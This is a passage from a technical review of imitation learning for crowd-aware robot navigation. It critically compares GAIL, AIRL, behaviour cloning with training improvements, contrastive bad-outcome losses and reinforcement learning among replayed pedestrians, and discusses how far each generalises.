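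The evidence for giving each person a separate reward is weaker than it first appears. In their abstract, Chandra and colleagues report a more than twofold improvement over single-agent inference on Speedway. Their detailed results show an improvement of about one and a half times, with an average error of 0.26 metres for the multi-agent method and 0.40 for the single-agent one. The errors at the end of the path were 0.60 and 0.80 metres. The gap does exceed a factor of two on ETH and UCY, where the average errors were 0.23 and 0.50 metres. On those datasets, the multi-agent method ranked third among the seven leading methods in their comparison.

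The single-agent method was also a weak baseline. Its average error on ETH and UCY was 0.50 metres, worse than the 0.39 metres that Schöller and colleagues found for a constant-velocity model. The Speedway examples recombine only 20 recorded paths, so a random split into training and test sets would almost certainly put the same paths in both. The Speedway result is therefore poor evidence of generalisation to new people.

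#### Tests in simulation

Henry and colleagues trained and tested their robot in a crowd simulator that lets people react to it. The robot's path was on average 0.9 units from the path a simulated person would have taken, compared with 1.4 for a robot that took the shortest path. The robot also joined a lane of people moving in its direction in a layout it had not trained on. But the simulated people chose their paths by optimising an objective, much as the method assumes people do. Real people may not, and the experiment did not test how well the method works when that assumption is wrong.

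Baghi and Dudek learned a reward from one UCY campus recording of real pedestrians, then tested the resulting policy in another campus recording and on a quieter city street. In each test, the agent replaced one pedestrian at a time and succeeded if it reached that person's last position without a collision. The learned reward led to more successful runs than an earlier inverse reinforcement learning method. A policy trained with a hand-written reward largely failed to avoid collisions.

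The hand-written reward was a weak baseline. It subtracted 1 for a collision but at most 0.004 for coming close, and only when the centres of the two bodies were within 0.4 metres. The agent therefore had little incentive to keep its distance beyond avoiding a collision. A more carefully designed hand-written reward might have done much better.

The policies with learned rewards came close to other people less often than the real pedestrians did. Baghi and Dudek suggest this may be because their agents walked alone, while many real pedestrians walked beside friends. So the missing group feature did not make the agents pass close to strangers in this test, though the test covered only replayed pedestrians in fairly open places.

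Kretzschmar and colleagues tested their joint model in ten scenarios with two replayed pedestrians in a hallway. Their robot never got stuck, and its smallest distance from a pedestrian averaged 0.34 metres. A planner that assumed people would keep a constant velocity came within 0.16 metres on average when it used a small safety margin. With a large margin, it kept 0.38 metres away but had to stop in 60% of time steps. In the recordings, the two pedestrians were making way for a third person, whom the robot replaced. The test therefore suits a robot that predicts people will make way, and does not show what would happen if they didn't.

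In Kathuria and colleagues' test, a robot meets a simulated person at a narrow doorway, and the person never backs off. People supplied 15 demonstrations covering seven combinations of start and goal positions, and the researchers added paths from nearby starting points. In 13 new combinations, each repeated five times, the robot succeeded in about 92% of runs, compared with about 82% without the penalty for differences between neighbouring cells.

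ORCA following the shortest path succeeded only in the three combinations where the robot and the person did not block each other. A simple rule that sent the robot back to its starting point whenever it got stuck did about as well as the learned reward without smoothing, but the robot took about 30 seconds longer to finish. The learned reward therefore helped the robot choose a good place to wait. The reward worked for new positions, but every test used the same doorway and only one other person, so there is little evidence about whether it would work in new places or crowds.

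#### Among real people

Kretzschmar and colleagues also demonstrated their method on a robotic wheelchair. In one run, two people walking side by side blocked a hallway, and the wheelchair moved aside, predicting that they would make room, which they did. In another, a pedestrian insisted on passing an obstacle on the side the wheelchair had planned to take, so the wheelchair updated its prediction and gave way. These runs show that the joint model can work with real people and recover from a wrong guess about sides, but there are too few of them to tell how often it would fail.

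Gonon and Billard learned their shared reward in a shopping mall and tested it on a wheelchair in a busy university corridor. In four of five trials, the wheelchair travelled the full distance of about 15 metres without interruption. However, the pedestrians usually did more than the wheelchair to avoid a collision, which explains some of that success.

In one encounter, a pedestrian had already turned to pass on one side when the wheelchair turned to pass on the other, which would have taken it across the pedestrian's path. Gonon and Billard also found that the wheelchair's plans could switch back and forth between left and right. The reward made both sides acceptable, and the planner did not stick to either.

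A supervisor had to stop the wheelchair in the remaining trial, when it tried to drive between two people standing too close together. One of them was distracted and had not seen it. Gonon and Billard partly blame errors in estimating speed, the weak penalty at short distances and the wheelchair's difficulty in following its planned path. They also blame the assumption, which came from the shared reward, that the pedestrian would cooperate.

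## Does adversarial imitation generalise better?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward and then needs a planner or more training to turn it into behaviour. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned whether the reward is worth learning if the aim is only to imitate. Their algorithm, GAIL, trains a policy directly against a classifier, using the classifier's score as the reward.

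### Turning a classifier's score into a reward

In each round, the classifier trains on recorded pairs of observations and actions mixed with pairs that the current policy produced in a simulator. It learns to estimate D(o, a), the probability that a pair with observation o and action a came from the recordings. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to collect more of the reward −ln(1 − D). Over many rounds, training looks for the policy π and classifier D that solve

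min over π, max over D: E_rec[ln D(o, a)] + E_π[ln(1 − D(o, a))] − λH(π)

Here E_rec is an average over recorded pairs, and E_π is an average over the policy's own pairs. H(π) measures how random the policy's actions are, and λ sets how strongly training encourages randomness.

The best possible classifier compares frequencies. If a pair makes up a share p of the recordings and a share q of the policy's behaviour, it contributes p ln D + q ln(1 − D) to the objective. That contribution is largest when p/D = q/(1 − D), which gives D = p/(p + q).

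| Share of recordings (p) | Share of the policy's behaviour (q) | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2% | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| 4% | 4% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2% | 6% | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0% | 4% | 0 | 0 |

The policy receives more reward for state-action pairs that people produced more often than it does, and less for pairs that it produces more often than people did. When the frequencies match everywhere, every pair receives the same reward.

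Ho and Ermon call these frequencies the occupancy measure, which they define as

ρ(o, a) = π(a | o) Σ γᵗ P(oₜ = o)

The sum runs over all time steps t, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. They show that no two policies have the same occupancy measure, so matching the demonstrator's exactly would reproduce the demonstrator's policy. They also prove that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning is a way of matching occupancy measures. GAIL measures the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) uses the same equivalence and notes that it requires an unrestricted choice of reward function. A real classifier is a network of limited size, so it can only approximate that unrestricted choice.

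### Why practice reduces drift

Unlike cloning, GAIL scores the situations that the policy's own errors lead to. If the policy ends up facing a wall from 20 centimetres away, where no recorded walker ever stood, the reward falls to almost zero. Situations that resemble the recordings get a higher reward, so the policy can learn both to avoid the wall and to turn back when it gets there, even if nobody has demonstrated the recovery.

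Suppose the damage at each step is between 0 and 1 and depends only on the observation and the action. If 2% of the policy's behaviour would have to change for its frequencies to match the demonstrator's, its average damage can be at most 0.02 higher. Over 100 steps, that adds at most the equivalent of two steps of maximum damage. This bound grows in proportion to the length of the run, whereas the worst case for cloning grows with its square. But the bound applies only where the frequencies match this closely, and training compares them only in the simulator.

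Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a humanoid figure walk. GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, even with few demonstrations. On the humanoid task it matched the demonstrator with every dataset size they tried, while cloning never got above 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, moving an arm to a target.

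These results are good evidence that practice can make up for a shortage of demonstrations. They provide little evidence about how the policies would perform in new places, because each policy was tested on the task it had practised. GAIL also needed about as much practice in the simulator as ordinary reinforcement learning had needed to train the demonstrators.

### What the classifier's score leaves out

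GAIL still learns to match the recordings, so it copies their biases, such as a local habit of passing on the right. If the recordings come from a quiet campus, the classifier will classify the shuffling of a dense crowd as bad imitation.

Ho and Ermon recognised that a policy that matched a finite recording exactly would have to avoid everything missing from it, including sensible actions that nobody recorded. The classifier reduces this problem by giving similar scores to similar state-action pairs, but this helps least at doorways and in standoffs.

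Rare behaviour can also disappear from the learned policy. Suppose people wait in 5% of recorded instants and the policy never waits. The resulting Jensen–Shannon divergence is only about 2.5% of its maximum, so the policy can look like a good imitation. A classifier that detected the gap would assign a very large reward to waiting, but the policy would never receive that reward because it never waits.

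The classifier can use any difference between the two sets of pairs, whether or not it matters for walking. For example, camera errors add jitter to recorded velocities, while a simulated agent moves smoothly. A classifier that detects this jitter will reward a policy for reproducing it.

The simulated crowd matters for the same reason. Replayed pedestrians respond to the person the agent has replaced. If that person stepped right and the agent steps left, an oncoming pedestrian may make room on the wrong side. The classifier will give this scene a low score because nothing in the recordings resembles it, and the low score will push the policy back towards the original path. If the simulated people follow ORCA instead, the classifier may classify their movements as artificial and penalise the agent for them.

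### Giving better demonstrations more weight

Xu and Karamouzas doubted GAIL partly because it usually assumes that the demonstrations are reliable. Some later methods relax this assumption by giving each recorded pair a confidence c, which estimates the probability that a good demonstrator would have produced it. People label some of the pairs, and a second network can estimate the confidence of the rest. In the objective, the average over the recordings becomes

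E_rec[(c / c̄) ln D(o, a)]

where c̄ is the average confidence. Suppose 10% of recorded pairs come from people looking at their phones, and a labeller gives these a confidence of 0.1 and all the others 0.95. The phone users' share of the weighted data falls from 10% to about 1%, so the policy has much less reason to copy them.

This works only if the labels are right and the recordings contain enough good behaviour to replace the bad. A labeller who sees only positions may be unable to tell a distracted walker from someone who rightly expected the other person to yield. Weighting whole paths could also make coverage worse. If a woman looks up from her phone and jumps aside, her path contains one of the few recorded recoveries, and a low weight would remove the recovery along with the lapse. Labelling each instant separately would keep the recovery, but it takes much more work. Neither approach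 can add encounters that the cameras never recorded.

### Recovering a reward that can be reused

GAIL does not produce a reward that is useful in a new place. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) therefore does not fully count it as inverse reinforcement learning. If training succeeds perfectly, the classifier outputs one half for every input, so its output cannot be used to work out how to behave in another street.

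Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) changes the form of the classifier so that it contains a reward:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | o)), with f = g(o) + γh(o′) − h(o)

Here o′ is the next observation. When the policy matches the demonstrator, D is one half, so exp(f) equals the demonstrator's probability of choosing the action. The function g is meant to capture what people value about a situation, such as having space around them. The function h accounts for the value a situation has because it leads to something good. Over a whole run, the h terms cancel except at the start and the end, so they do not change which behaviour is best. A designer can discard h and train a new policy in a new place with g as its reward.

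The guarantee that g is the true reward, apart from a constant, holds only if the reward depends on the situation alone and each action has a predictable result. Crowds violate both conditions. People may dislike sharp turns, which are actions, and the result of stepping into a gap is unpredictable when the oncoming person may not make way. The ambiguity described in the previous section can then return. To train the new policy, AIRL also needs a simulator of the new place in which people behave realistically.

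### When every agent is learning

*Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) gives two reasons why most single-agent methods do not carry over to training many agents together. Several stable patterns of behaviour may be possible, such as everyone passing on the right or everyone passing on the left, and each agent's surroundings keep changing as the other agents learn. The paper extends GAIL to many agents, assuming that the demonstrators' behaviour is an equilibrium. Pedestrians who are distracted or surprised don't fit that assumption well.

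In *DecompGAIL*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) found another reason why training becomes unstable. Suppose a simulated car drives well while two cars near it collide. The classifier's input includes all three cars, and it gives the careful driver a low score because real recordings rarely contain such a collision. The problem gets worse with more neighbours, because five neighbours form 10 pairs that could interact unrealistically, and 20 form 190.

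The researchers tested this by training ordinary GAIL on recorded Waymo road traffic with the 5 nearest neighbours, the 10 nearest, or everyone within 60 metres. As the number of neighbours grew, the classifier's scores fell and became more erratic, and the simulated traffic became less realistic.

They then split the classifier into two parts. One scored each agent's motion relative to the road, and the other scored its motion relative to each neighbour, one pair at a time. Neither part could penalise an agent for a collision between two others. This version started from a cloned policy and raised the overall realism score from 0.7836 to 0.7889 on 880 validation scenes. Most of the improvement was in interactions, and the score for matching the real collision rate rose from 0.967 to 0.984.

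Adversarial training does not always improve a policy, however. When Guo and colleagues removed the part that scored interactions, overall realism fell to 0.7772, below that of the cloned policy. On a public leaderboard, the full method had the highest realism score, but its displacement error was slightly higher than that of the cloned model it was built on. The test scenes came from the same large dataset as the training scenes, so the gain shows that the training helped on familiar kinds of road.

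The split classifier may suit roads better than crowds. It compares a walker with one neighbour at a time, so it cannot detect that two people are together and is unlikely to penalise someone for walking between them.

### Testing GAIL in new layouts

Qiao and colleagues compared cloning and GAIL in crowds that differed substantially from the training data. They used three kinds of simulated scenario:

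- **Standard layouts:** six crowded benchmarks, including evacuations through doorways 2.4 and 1.4 metres wide, a circle crossing, and hallways with two or four streams of people.
- **Small scenarios:** 4,000 training scenes with randomly placed obstacles, starting points and destinations, plus 100 for testing. The demonstrator was the social force model.
- **Random snapshots:** single instants with neighbours placed at random and no obstacles, in which ORCA supplied the correct velocity.

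They cloned one policy from each kind of scenario and trained GAIL on the standard layouts and the small scenarios. GAIL needs complete paths, so they could not train it on the snapshots. All five policies used networks with six layers of 100 units, and each kind of scenario supplied about 1.6 million training pairs. The agents sensed the distance and relative speed of whatever surrounded them. A separate route planner guided them around obstacles but did not account for other moving agents.

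Qiao and colleagues measured how far each agent strayed from the demonstrator's path, how often agents collided with one another and how often they hit obstacles. They ranked the policies on each measure. The table lists all three policies from best to worst for the simulated tests, and the best two of five for the station. The training data is in brackets.

| Test | Closeness to the path | Avoiding other agents | Avoiding obstacles |
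|---|---|---|---|
| Standard layouts | Clone (small), clone (snapshots), GAIL (small) | Clone (small), clone (snapshots), GAIL (small) | GAIL (small), clone (small), clone (snapshots) |
| Small scenarios | Clone (standard), GAIL (standard), clone (snapshots) | Clone (snapshots), clone (standard), GAIL (standard) | Clone (snapshots), clone (standard), GAIL (standard) |
| Real station | Clone (snapshots), GAIL (small) | GAIL (standard), clone (standard) | Clone (snapshots), GAIL (small) |

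The fairest comparison of the methods is between policies trained on the same data. In the simulated tests, cloning did better in five of the six such comparisons. The exception was obstacle collisions in the standard layouts, where GAIL had fewer, but this was hardly a success. Videos showed that only a few GAIL agents went through the doorways, slowly. The others wandered nearby until time ran out, so they were unlikely to hit the door frames.

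GAIL's reward may have contributed to the loitering. Because −ln(1 − D) is never negative, an agent can sometimes collect more by staying longer. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, an agent that earns 0.69 per step and arrives after 40 steps collects about 28. One that behaves less convincingly and earns 0.36 per step, but stays for 100 steps, collects about 36. This would explain the loitering only if training runs ended on arrival, and Qiao and colleagues did not test whether it does.

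Varied training data reduced collisions in the simulated tests. In the standard layouts, the clone trained on small scenarios collided less than the one trained on snapshots. In the small scenarios, the clone trained on snapshots collided less than the one trained on six standard layouts, even though the snapshots contained no obstacles. The amount of data was almost the same each time, so it cannot explain the differences. The demonstrators may explain part of the first difference, since the snapshots came from ORCA and the small scenarios from the social force model.

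#### The station results

For the final test, the researchers placed the policies in a simulated copy of a 25-by-100-metre train station. Starting points and destinations came from recordings of real pedestrians, about 500 in four minutes.

No method was clearly best there. Qiao and colleagues concluded that designers face a trade-off, but GAIL ranked somewhat better than that suggests. The top two places show which policy did better in three pairs, each trained on the same data, and GAIL was ahead in all three. The two policies that were best at avoiding other agents were trained on the standard layouts, so varied data did not always give better results.

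The obstacle results from the station deserve little weight. The team inferred the obstacles' positions from where nobody had walked. An agent that strayed slightly into an obstacle could no longer detect it, and the route planner might then send the agent straight through. The path scores are also hard to interpret, because every policy had learned from a hand-written rule but was compared with real people.

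#### Does the policy absorb its surroundings?

Qiao and colleagues suggest that GAIL transfers badly because the policy absorbs its training environment. They rewrite a policy in terms of its occupancy measure:

π(a | o) = ρ(o, a) / [p₀(o) + γ Σ P(o | o′, a′) ρ(o′, a′)]

Here p₀ is the probability of starting with each observation, the sum covers all earlier observations o′ and actions a′, and P is the probability that taking action a′ after observing o′ leads to o. P depends on the positions of walls and the movements of other people. They argue that a policy learned by matching ρ therefore carries information about those surroundings and fits less well when the surroundings change.

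The equation alone does not establish this, because it holds for every policy, including a cloned one. The denominator is the total frequency of o, so dividing by it removes the effect of how often o occurs. If GAIL matched the demonstrator perfectly, it would recover the demonstrator's rule, whatever building it trained in.

The explanation is more plausible for imperfect policies. GAIL practises in situations that its own actions produce in the training scenes, so it may learn behaviour that works only there. The clone that did best in the standard layouts was trained on the same 4,000 small scenarios as GAIL, but never acted in them during training. Changing how varied GAIL's practice scenes are, while keeping the demonstrations the same, would show whether this is the cause.

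The study has other limits. Its rankings do not show whether the winner had one fewer collision or a thousand fewer. Agents that collided kept their velocity, so pushing through a doorway did not slow them down. The study also tested only one configuration of GAIL. That configuration had no reward for randomness, and the study does not report starting it from a cloned policy. The results are good evidence that GAIL can generalise worse than cloning, but not that it usually does.

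### Why other studies favour GAIL

Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reached the opposite conclusion in *Socially Compliant Navigation through Raw Depth Inputs with Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Their simulated robot used a depth camera and met people in six kinds of encounter, such as overtaking someone or passing between members of a group. The researchers took 10,000 training pairs from the social force model and held out 2,000 of them to check the cloned policy.

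They first trained a cloned policy and then improved it with GAIL. They trained on all six encounters in turn because they thought the original method, which trains on one task at a time, would limit generalisation. They also added a penalty for hitting pedestrians, in case the demonstrations were not good enough.

In each of the six encounters, the GAIL policy kept further from people than the clone did, on average over ten test runs. It was also quicker in most encounters, though slightly slower in two of the easy ones. It could pass between people in a group and get out of a group, while the clone failed at both. The team then ran the GAIL policy on a real robot in an office, but reported no scores from those runs.

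The robot met the same six kinds of encounter in training, so this test measured performance on familiar encounters more than generalisation. The collision penalty also gave GAIL information that the clone never received. A version trained with the penalty but no classifier would show how much of the improvement came from imitation.

The amount of data may explain more of the disagreement. Qiao and colleagues had about 200 times as many training pairs, so practice had less to add. That fits Ho and Ermon's results, in which cloning often performed satisfactorily with enough demonstrations.

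Fahad, Yang and Guo, in *Learning Human Navigation Behavior Using Measured Human Trajectories in Crowded Spaces*, used recordings of people in the ATC shopping mall. They rebuilt the mall in a simulator, replaced one recorded walker at a time with a robot that followed the same path, and computed what its laser scanner would have detected. They then used GAIL to train a policy on these readings.

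Fahad and colleagues tested the policy by substituting it for 200 other walkers while everyone else followed their recorded paths. It collided only once, with a fixed obstacle. Over 4.8 seconds, its average distance from the person's real path was 0.28 metres, and it ended 0.58 metres away. The team's earlier inverse reinforcement learning method had corresponding errors of 0.12 and 0.27 metres on the same dataset, though it used hand-designed features instead of sensor readings.

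The low collision count is encouraging, because the policy learned from real people and nobody made way for it during the test. But the test used the same mall as the training data, and the comparison did not include a cloned policy. The team left tests on other datasets for future work.

| | Qiao and colleagues | Tai and colleagues | Fahad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | Hand-written rules | Social force model | Real people in a mall |
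| Help for GAIL | None reported | Cloned start, collision penalty | None reported |
| Other people in the test | More copies of the policy | Social force model | Replayed |
| What was new in the test | Layout and encounters | Very little | The individual walkers |
| GAIL against cloning | Worse in simulation, mixed at the station | Better | Not compared |

The behaviour of the other people in the tests could also explain some of the disagreement. In Tai and colleagues' simulator, pedestrians moved away from the robot, which made its mistakes easier to recover from. Qiao and colleagues' agents all ran the same policy, so one agent that hesitated in a doorway could block everyone behind it.

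GAIL has also been used to generate the crowd itself. *Understanding Human Behaviors in Crowds by Imitating the Decision-Making Process* (2018) extended it to recorded pedestrians and added a way for simulated people to exchange information. Xia and colleagues describe SocialGAIL, a 2024 system that uses GAIL to imitate social interactions and generate paths. They chose a diffusion model for their own pedestrians because it can produce varied paths and indicate how uncertain those paths are. The tests described earlier compared the diffusion model only with the social force model, so they don't show whether it generalises better than SocialGAIL.

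## Is the fault in the data or in how they are used?

A policy trained on recorded walkers may fail because of the recordings, the way it was trained on them, or its lack of practice.

The argument for blaming the data is that no training method can recover what the recordings leave out. They contain few near-collisions, and they never show how one pedestrian would have responded if another had stepped the other way. Two policies could match every recorded instant equally well but produce different actions half a second before a collision, and the data would provide no basis for choosing the better one.

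Researchers may be judging the recordings by policies that were badly trained on them. Most moments in the recordings show someone walking steadily, so a network can reach a low error while ignoring the people nearby. If a different way of training on the same recordings produces a good policy, a shortage of data cannot have been the main problem.

In *From Seeing to Experiencing*, He, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue that a navigation policy needs practice as well as recordings, because video teaches it what actions look like but not how to recover when something goes wrong. They still use recordings because policies trained only in simulators have generalised poorly to real streets. They train a network on 100 hours of navigation video, then use reinforcement learning in a simulator to adjust only a small part of it, so that it keeps what it learned from the video.

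All three explanations could be partly right, but they lead to different predictions.

| Main problem | Better training on the same recordings | More varied recordings | Practice among the same recorded people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Helps little | Help a lot | Helps little |
| Poor training | Helps a lot | Help less | Adds little to better training |
| Lack of practice | Helps little | Help little | Helps a lot |

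### The same 11 hours, trained differently

The Toronto study by Han and colleagues tests the training explanation most directly, because the data stayed the same. Their robot followed a set path under a conventional controller, and an operator took over when people made it necessary. They recorded 11 hours this way, often between classes, with 5 to 30 people around the robot. In 73% of the demonstrations, the robot was just following its controller, so a policy could match most of the data without responding to people at all.

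A policy trained by plain cloning succeeded in 30 of 108 simulated runs (27.8%). A policy cloned from the same data, but with several changes to the training, succeeded in 106 (98.1%). Han and colleagues then removed the changes one at a time to see which mattered.

| Change to the training | Purpose | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, applied separately from error correction | Keeps the network's weights small | Large |
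| Moving the weights 30% of the way towards random values every 50,000 steps | Keeps the network able to learn | Large |
| Mirroring every scene | Adds the same encounters on the other side | Large |
| Choosing left, straight or right before an exact velocity | Avoids averaging two good options | Modest (93.5% success without it) |
| Predicting three actions at a time | Plans slightly further ahead | Modest |
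| Giving the path less room in the network than the people | Discourages the policy from ignoring people | Small |

Han and colleagues suspect that the random disturbances help because the policy is learning both to follow a path and to avoid people, and the importance of each task varies from one batch of examples to the next. They have not tested this explanation.

Mirroring helps partly by filling a gap in the data. In a separate experiment with simulated demonstrations, the researchers removed every clockwise path from the training set. The policy trained with mirroring did almost as well as before, while the plain clone did much worse on clockwise paths. The designers knew that a left turn is a reflected right turn, and they used this to make up for the missing paths. The experiment supports the missing-data explanation as well as the training one, although the remedy required no new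 recordings.

The 93.5% figure comes from a policy that had all the other changes but output a single continuous velocity for each step. Han and colleagues expected this policy to perform poorly, since mirroring guarantees that the data contain passes on both sides. But a mirrored scene conflicts with the original only when the two look nearly the same, as in an exactly head-on meeting. Averaging left and right can cause a collision there, but it explains few of the plain clone's failures. The other changes together raised success from 27.8% to 93.5%, and fixing the averaging then raised it to 98.1%.

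The simulated people followed ORCA and mostly made way for the robot. With four to six real people, the plain clone succeeded in 9 of 24 runs (38%) and the improved policy in 19 of 24 (79%). Collisions fell from 0.06 to 0.01 per metre and became milder, because the improved policy tended to clip people while turning instead of driving straight into them. A difference in success this large is unlikely to be chance, even with only 24 runs per policy.

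The results are strong evidence that poor training caused most of the plain clone's failures. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar places, because the robot always had a path to follow and the test paths were simple straight lines and curves. More data can make up for plain training. In the simulated experiments, the plain clone had a higher success rate than the improved policy once both had 500,000 training steps of data, although it still earned less reward.

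### Adding bad outcomes

Another way to use the same recordings is to teach the policy what the recorded people were avoiding. *Social NCE* (Liu, Yan and Alahi, 2020) does this with invented bad outcomes. For each recorded moment, the good outcome is the position the demonstrator reached shortly afterwards. The bad outcomes are eight points around each neighbour's position at that later time, where the agent should not be. In the navigation tests, these points are 0.6 metres from the neighbour.

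One network turns the current scene into a list of numbers, q, and another turns each possible future position into a list, k. Training adds this term to the ordinary cloning loss:

L = −ln [exp(q·k⁺ / τ) / Σ exp(q·k / τ)]

Here k⁺ stands for the good position, the sum covers the good and bad positions, and τ is a constant set to 0.1. The loss is small when q is much more similar to k⁺ than to any of the bad positions. The network must encode where the neighbours are going to make the loss small, which plain cloning does not require.

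In a simulator with five pedestrians, this term cut the clone's collision rate from 11.1% to 3.4% without making its journeys noticeably longer. When the researchers placed the bad points at random, the rate rose to 18.6%, perhaps because some of those points were good places to walk. The choice of bad outcomes therefore mattered more than the extra term. Using positions only one step ahead did not help either, and the best result came from using positions one to four steps ahead.

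The invented outcomes also reduced the amount of data needed. The plain clone collided in 29% of tests when trained on 2,000 demonstration runs. With the extra term, a policy trained on 2,000 runs had a collision rate similar to that of the plain clone trained on 5,000. Sen, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility Report*, retrained the policy with the original code and measured a collision rate of 3.36%, so the main result is reproducible.

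The experiment supports both the missing-data and the training explanations. The demonstrations contained too little about danger, but adding the common knowledge that two people cannot occupy the same spot made up for much of this gap. However, the demonstrator was a trained policy in a simulator, and the test used the same simulator. For real pedestrians, Liu, Yan and Alahi tested only prediction. On ETH and UCY, the share of cases with predicted collisions fell from 4.70% to 2.96% for one network and from 1.37% to 0.93% for another, with almost no change in accuracy.

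*Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded crashes instead of invented ones. The team collected successful and failed runs from a trained policy in a cluttered simulated room. A value network learns from all the runs how much reward to expect after each action, but the policy copies only the successful runs, because copying the failed ones would teach it to crash. Each copied action is weighted by exp(A), where A is how much more reward the value network predicts for that action than is usual in the same situation. An action with A = 1 counts 2.7 times as much as an average one, and an action with A = −1 counts 0.37 times as much. A successful run that squeezed past a corner where others crashed therefore has less influence on the policy.

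The method collided in 10.9% of tests, compared with 13.1% for a policy that simply imitated the successful runs. Mixing the crashes into all parts of the training raised the rate to 14.8%. But the same algorithm without any crash data collided in 12.3%, so the crash data lowered the rate by only about 1.4 percentage points, which is less than the typical variation between repeated trials. Nearly all the tests involved stationary obstacles, and only one demonstration involved a pedestrian, so the study is weak evidence about crowds. The method also depends on practice, since some policy has to crash before anyone can record the crashes.

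### Practising among recorded people

Wang and colleagues used the walking-tour videos from earlier sections both as examples for policies to copy and as surroundings for them to practise in. Their software estimates which ground is walkable and where the pedestrians are in each 20-second clip. A simulated robot can then go anywhere on the resulting map while the people follow their recorded paths. The researchers trained policies on 6,075 clips and tested them on 2,155 clips from other cities.

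A policy that imitated the person carrying the camera succeeded in 55.3% of the test clips, hitting pedestrians in 32.1% and fixed obstacles in 11.2%. A policy trained from scratch by reinforcement learning in the same clips succeeded in 91.4%. Starting reinforcement learning from the imitating policy gave 90.0%, so imitating first brought no benefit.

This is the strongest result for the practice explanation, but the gap of 36 percentage points exaggerates the weakness of imitation. As described earlier, even the walker's own path met the simulator's collision-free criteria in only 72% of clips, so a perfect copy would close less than half of the gap. An imperfect copy could beat 72% by straying from the path in helpful ways, but imitation does not reward it for doing so.

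The figure may be low partly because the robot took up 0.7 by 0.5 metres, more floor than most people do. A gap wide enough for the walker could be too narrow for the robot. The other policy was trained by reinforcement learning under the collision rules used in the test, so it could learn to leave more room.

The imitating policy also seems to have been trained fairly simply, since Wang and colleagues do not report using the mirroring or weight disturbances that helped so much in Toronto. A fairer comparison would apply those changes to the walking videos and leave out clips in which the walker's own path fails. Imitation would then probably do better than 55%, but it is unclear whether it would approach 91%.

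The simulator also assumes that ground the camera never captured is free of obstacles, which could inflate the practised policy's results. The final policy, which had more training, travelled mostly on such ground for 15% of its distance, compared with 11% for the recorded walkers. When the researchers penalised a policy for using unseen ground, its success fell from 91.4% to 87.4%. The assumption therefore cannot explain most of the practised policy's lead over imitation.

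### Do the people in the simulator need to react?

Wang and colleagues also trained policies among two kinds of reactive people. One kind followed the social force model while trying to keep to their recorded paths, and the other followed Trajectron++, a prediction network trained on the same videos. The table shows each policy's success rate in the test clips with all three kinds of people, and in Arena, a separate simulator with realistic street scenes and reactive pedestrians.

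| People during training | Test: replayed | Test: social force | Test: Trajectron++ | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed | 91.4% | 93.4% | 91.9% | 81.2% |
| Social force | 75.6% | 88.7% | 75.5% | 58.1% |
| Trajectron++ | 90.0% | 93.3% | 91.3% | 70.0% |

The policy trained among pedestrians simulated with the social force model did worst, even when it was tested among pedestrians of the same kind. It probably learned to rely on people making way, a dependence that Yao and colleagues found. Its collision rates fit this explanation, since it hit pedestrians in 7.6% of clips when they followed the social force model and in 21.1% when they did not react.

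In Arena's 160 scenarios, the best earlier method tested, HEIGHT, succeeded in 75.0%. Its result differed from that of the policy trained among replayed pedestrians by 6 points, which is within the margin of error. In the most crowded scenarios, with 10 to 14 people, the policy trained among replayed pedestrians succeeded in 74.2% and HEIGHT in 53.2%, although only HEIGHT had a laser scanner and a planned route.

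The researchers then tried the policies on a four-legged robot, which met people in five scripted encounters indoors and five outdoors, each run twice. The policy trained among replayed people succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, and the one trained with Trajectron++ in 15. A standard planner that treated people as obstacles at their current positions succeeded in 8. Chance could easily explain the difference between 19 and 15, but is very unlikely to explain the one between 19 and 8. Neither the robot trials nor the Arena tests included the imitating policy, so the evidence that practice beats imitation comes only from the video simulator.

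These results suggest that recorded people can be more useful as pedestrians for a policy to train around than as examples for it to copy. They also weaken the objection that recorded people don't respond to the policy, because the policy coped with reactive people without ever having seen anyone respond to it. But the test clips had an average of only 2.3 pedestrians in view, and the missing responses could matter much more in a packed corridor.

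### How far does more data go?

The amount of training video still mattered even with practice. The practised policy succeeded in 81.8% of test clips when trained on 25% of the videos, 88.2% with half of them and 91.4% with all of them, using the same number of practice steps each time. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 13.5% to 5.0% and then to 4.4%, so most of that improvement came from the first doubling. This supports the missing-data explanation, although each increase added more hours and more streets, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

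Researchers have measured the effect of more demonstrations over a much larger range for cars. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports that closed-loop failures fell as a power law in the computing power used for training. A power law means diminishing returns. For example, if each doubling of computing power removes a fifth of the failures, halving the failures takes about three doublings, or eight times as much, and halving them again takes another eightfold increase.

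Other driving studies find that improvement slows sharply as data are added. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), cloned policies approached a plateau after about 20,000 recorded scenes. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) estimates that, after 8,192 hours of driving, reducing the error at the end of the predicted path by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, and reducing it by 3% would take about 29,000. Lane changes, which depend on other drivers, were among the manoeuvres that improved slowly.

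Crowd recordings are far smaller. SCAND contains 8.7 hours and the walking-video training set contains 33.8, so more data would probably still bring sizeable gains. But the slow progress on lane changes suggests that performance in the most important encounters may be the last to improve.

#### Large navigation models

Large navigation models learn from many robots, places and web videos, and steer directly from camera images. *SidewalkBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on simulated pavements. The models trained on general data did much worse than those trained on data from robots that people had driven along pavements. ViNT, one of the general models, completed only 15% of its route on average on straight pavements with no pedestrians, so crowds were not its main problem.

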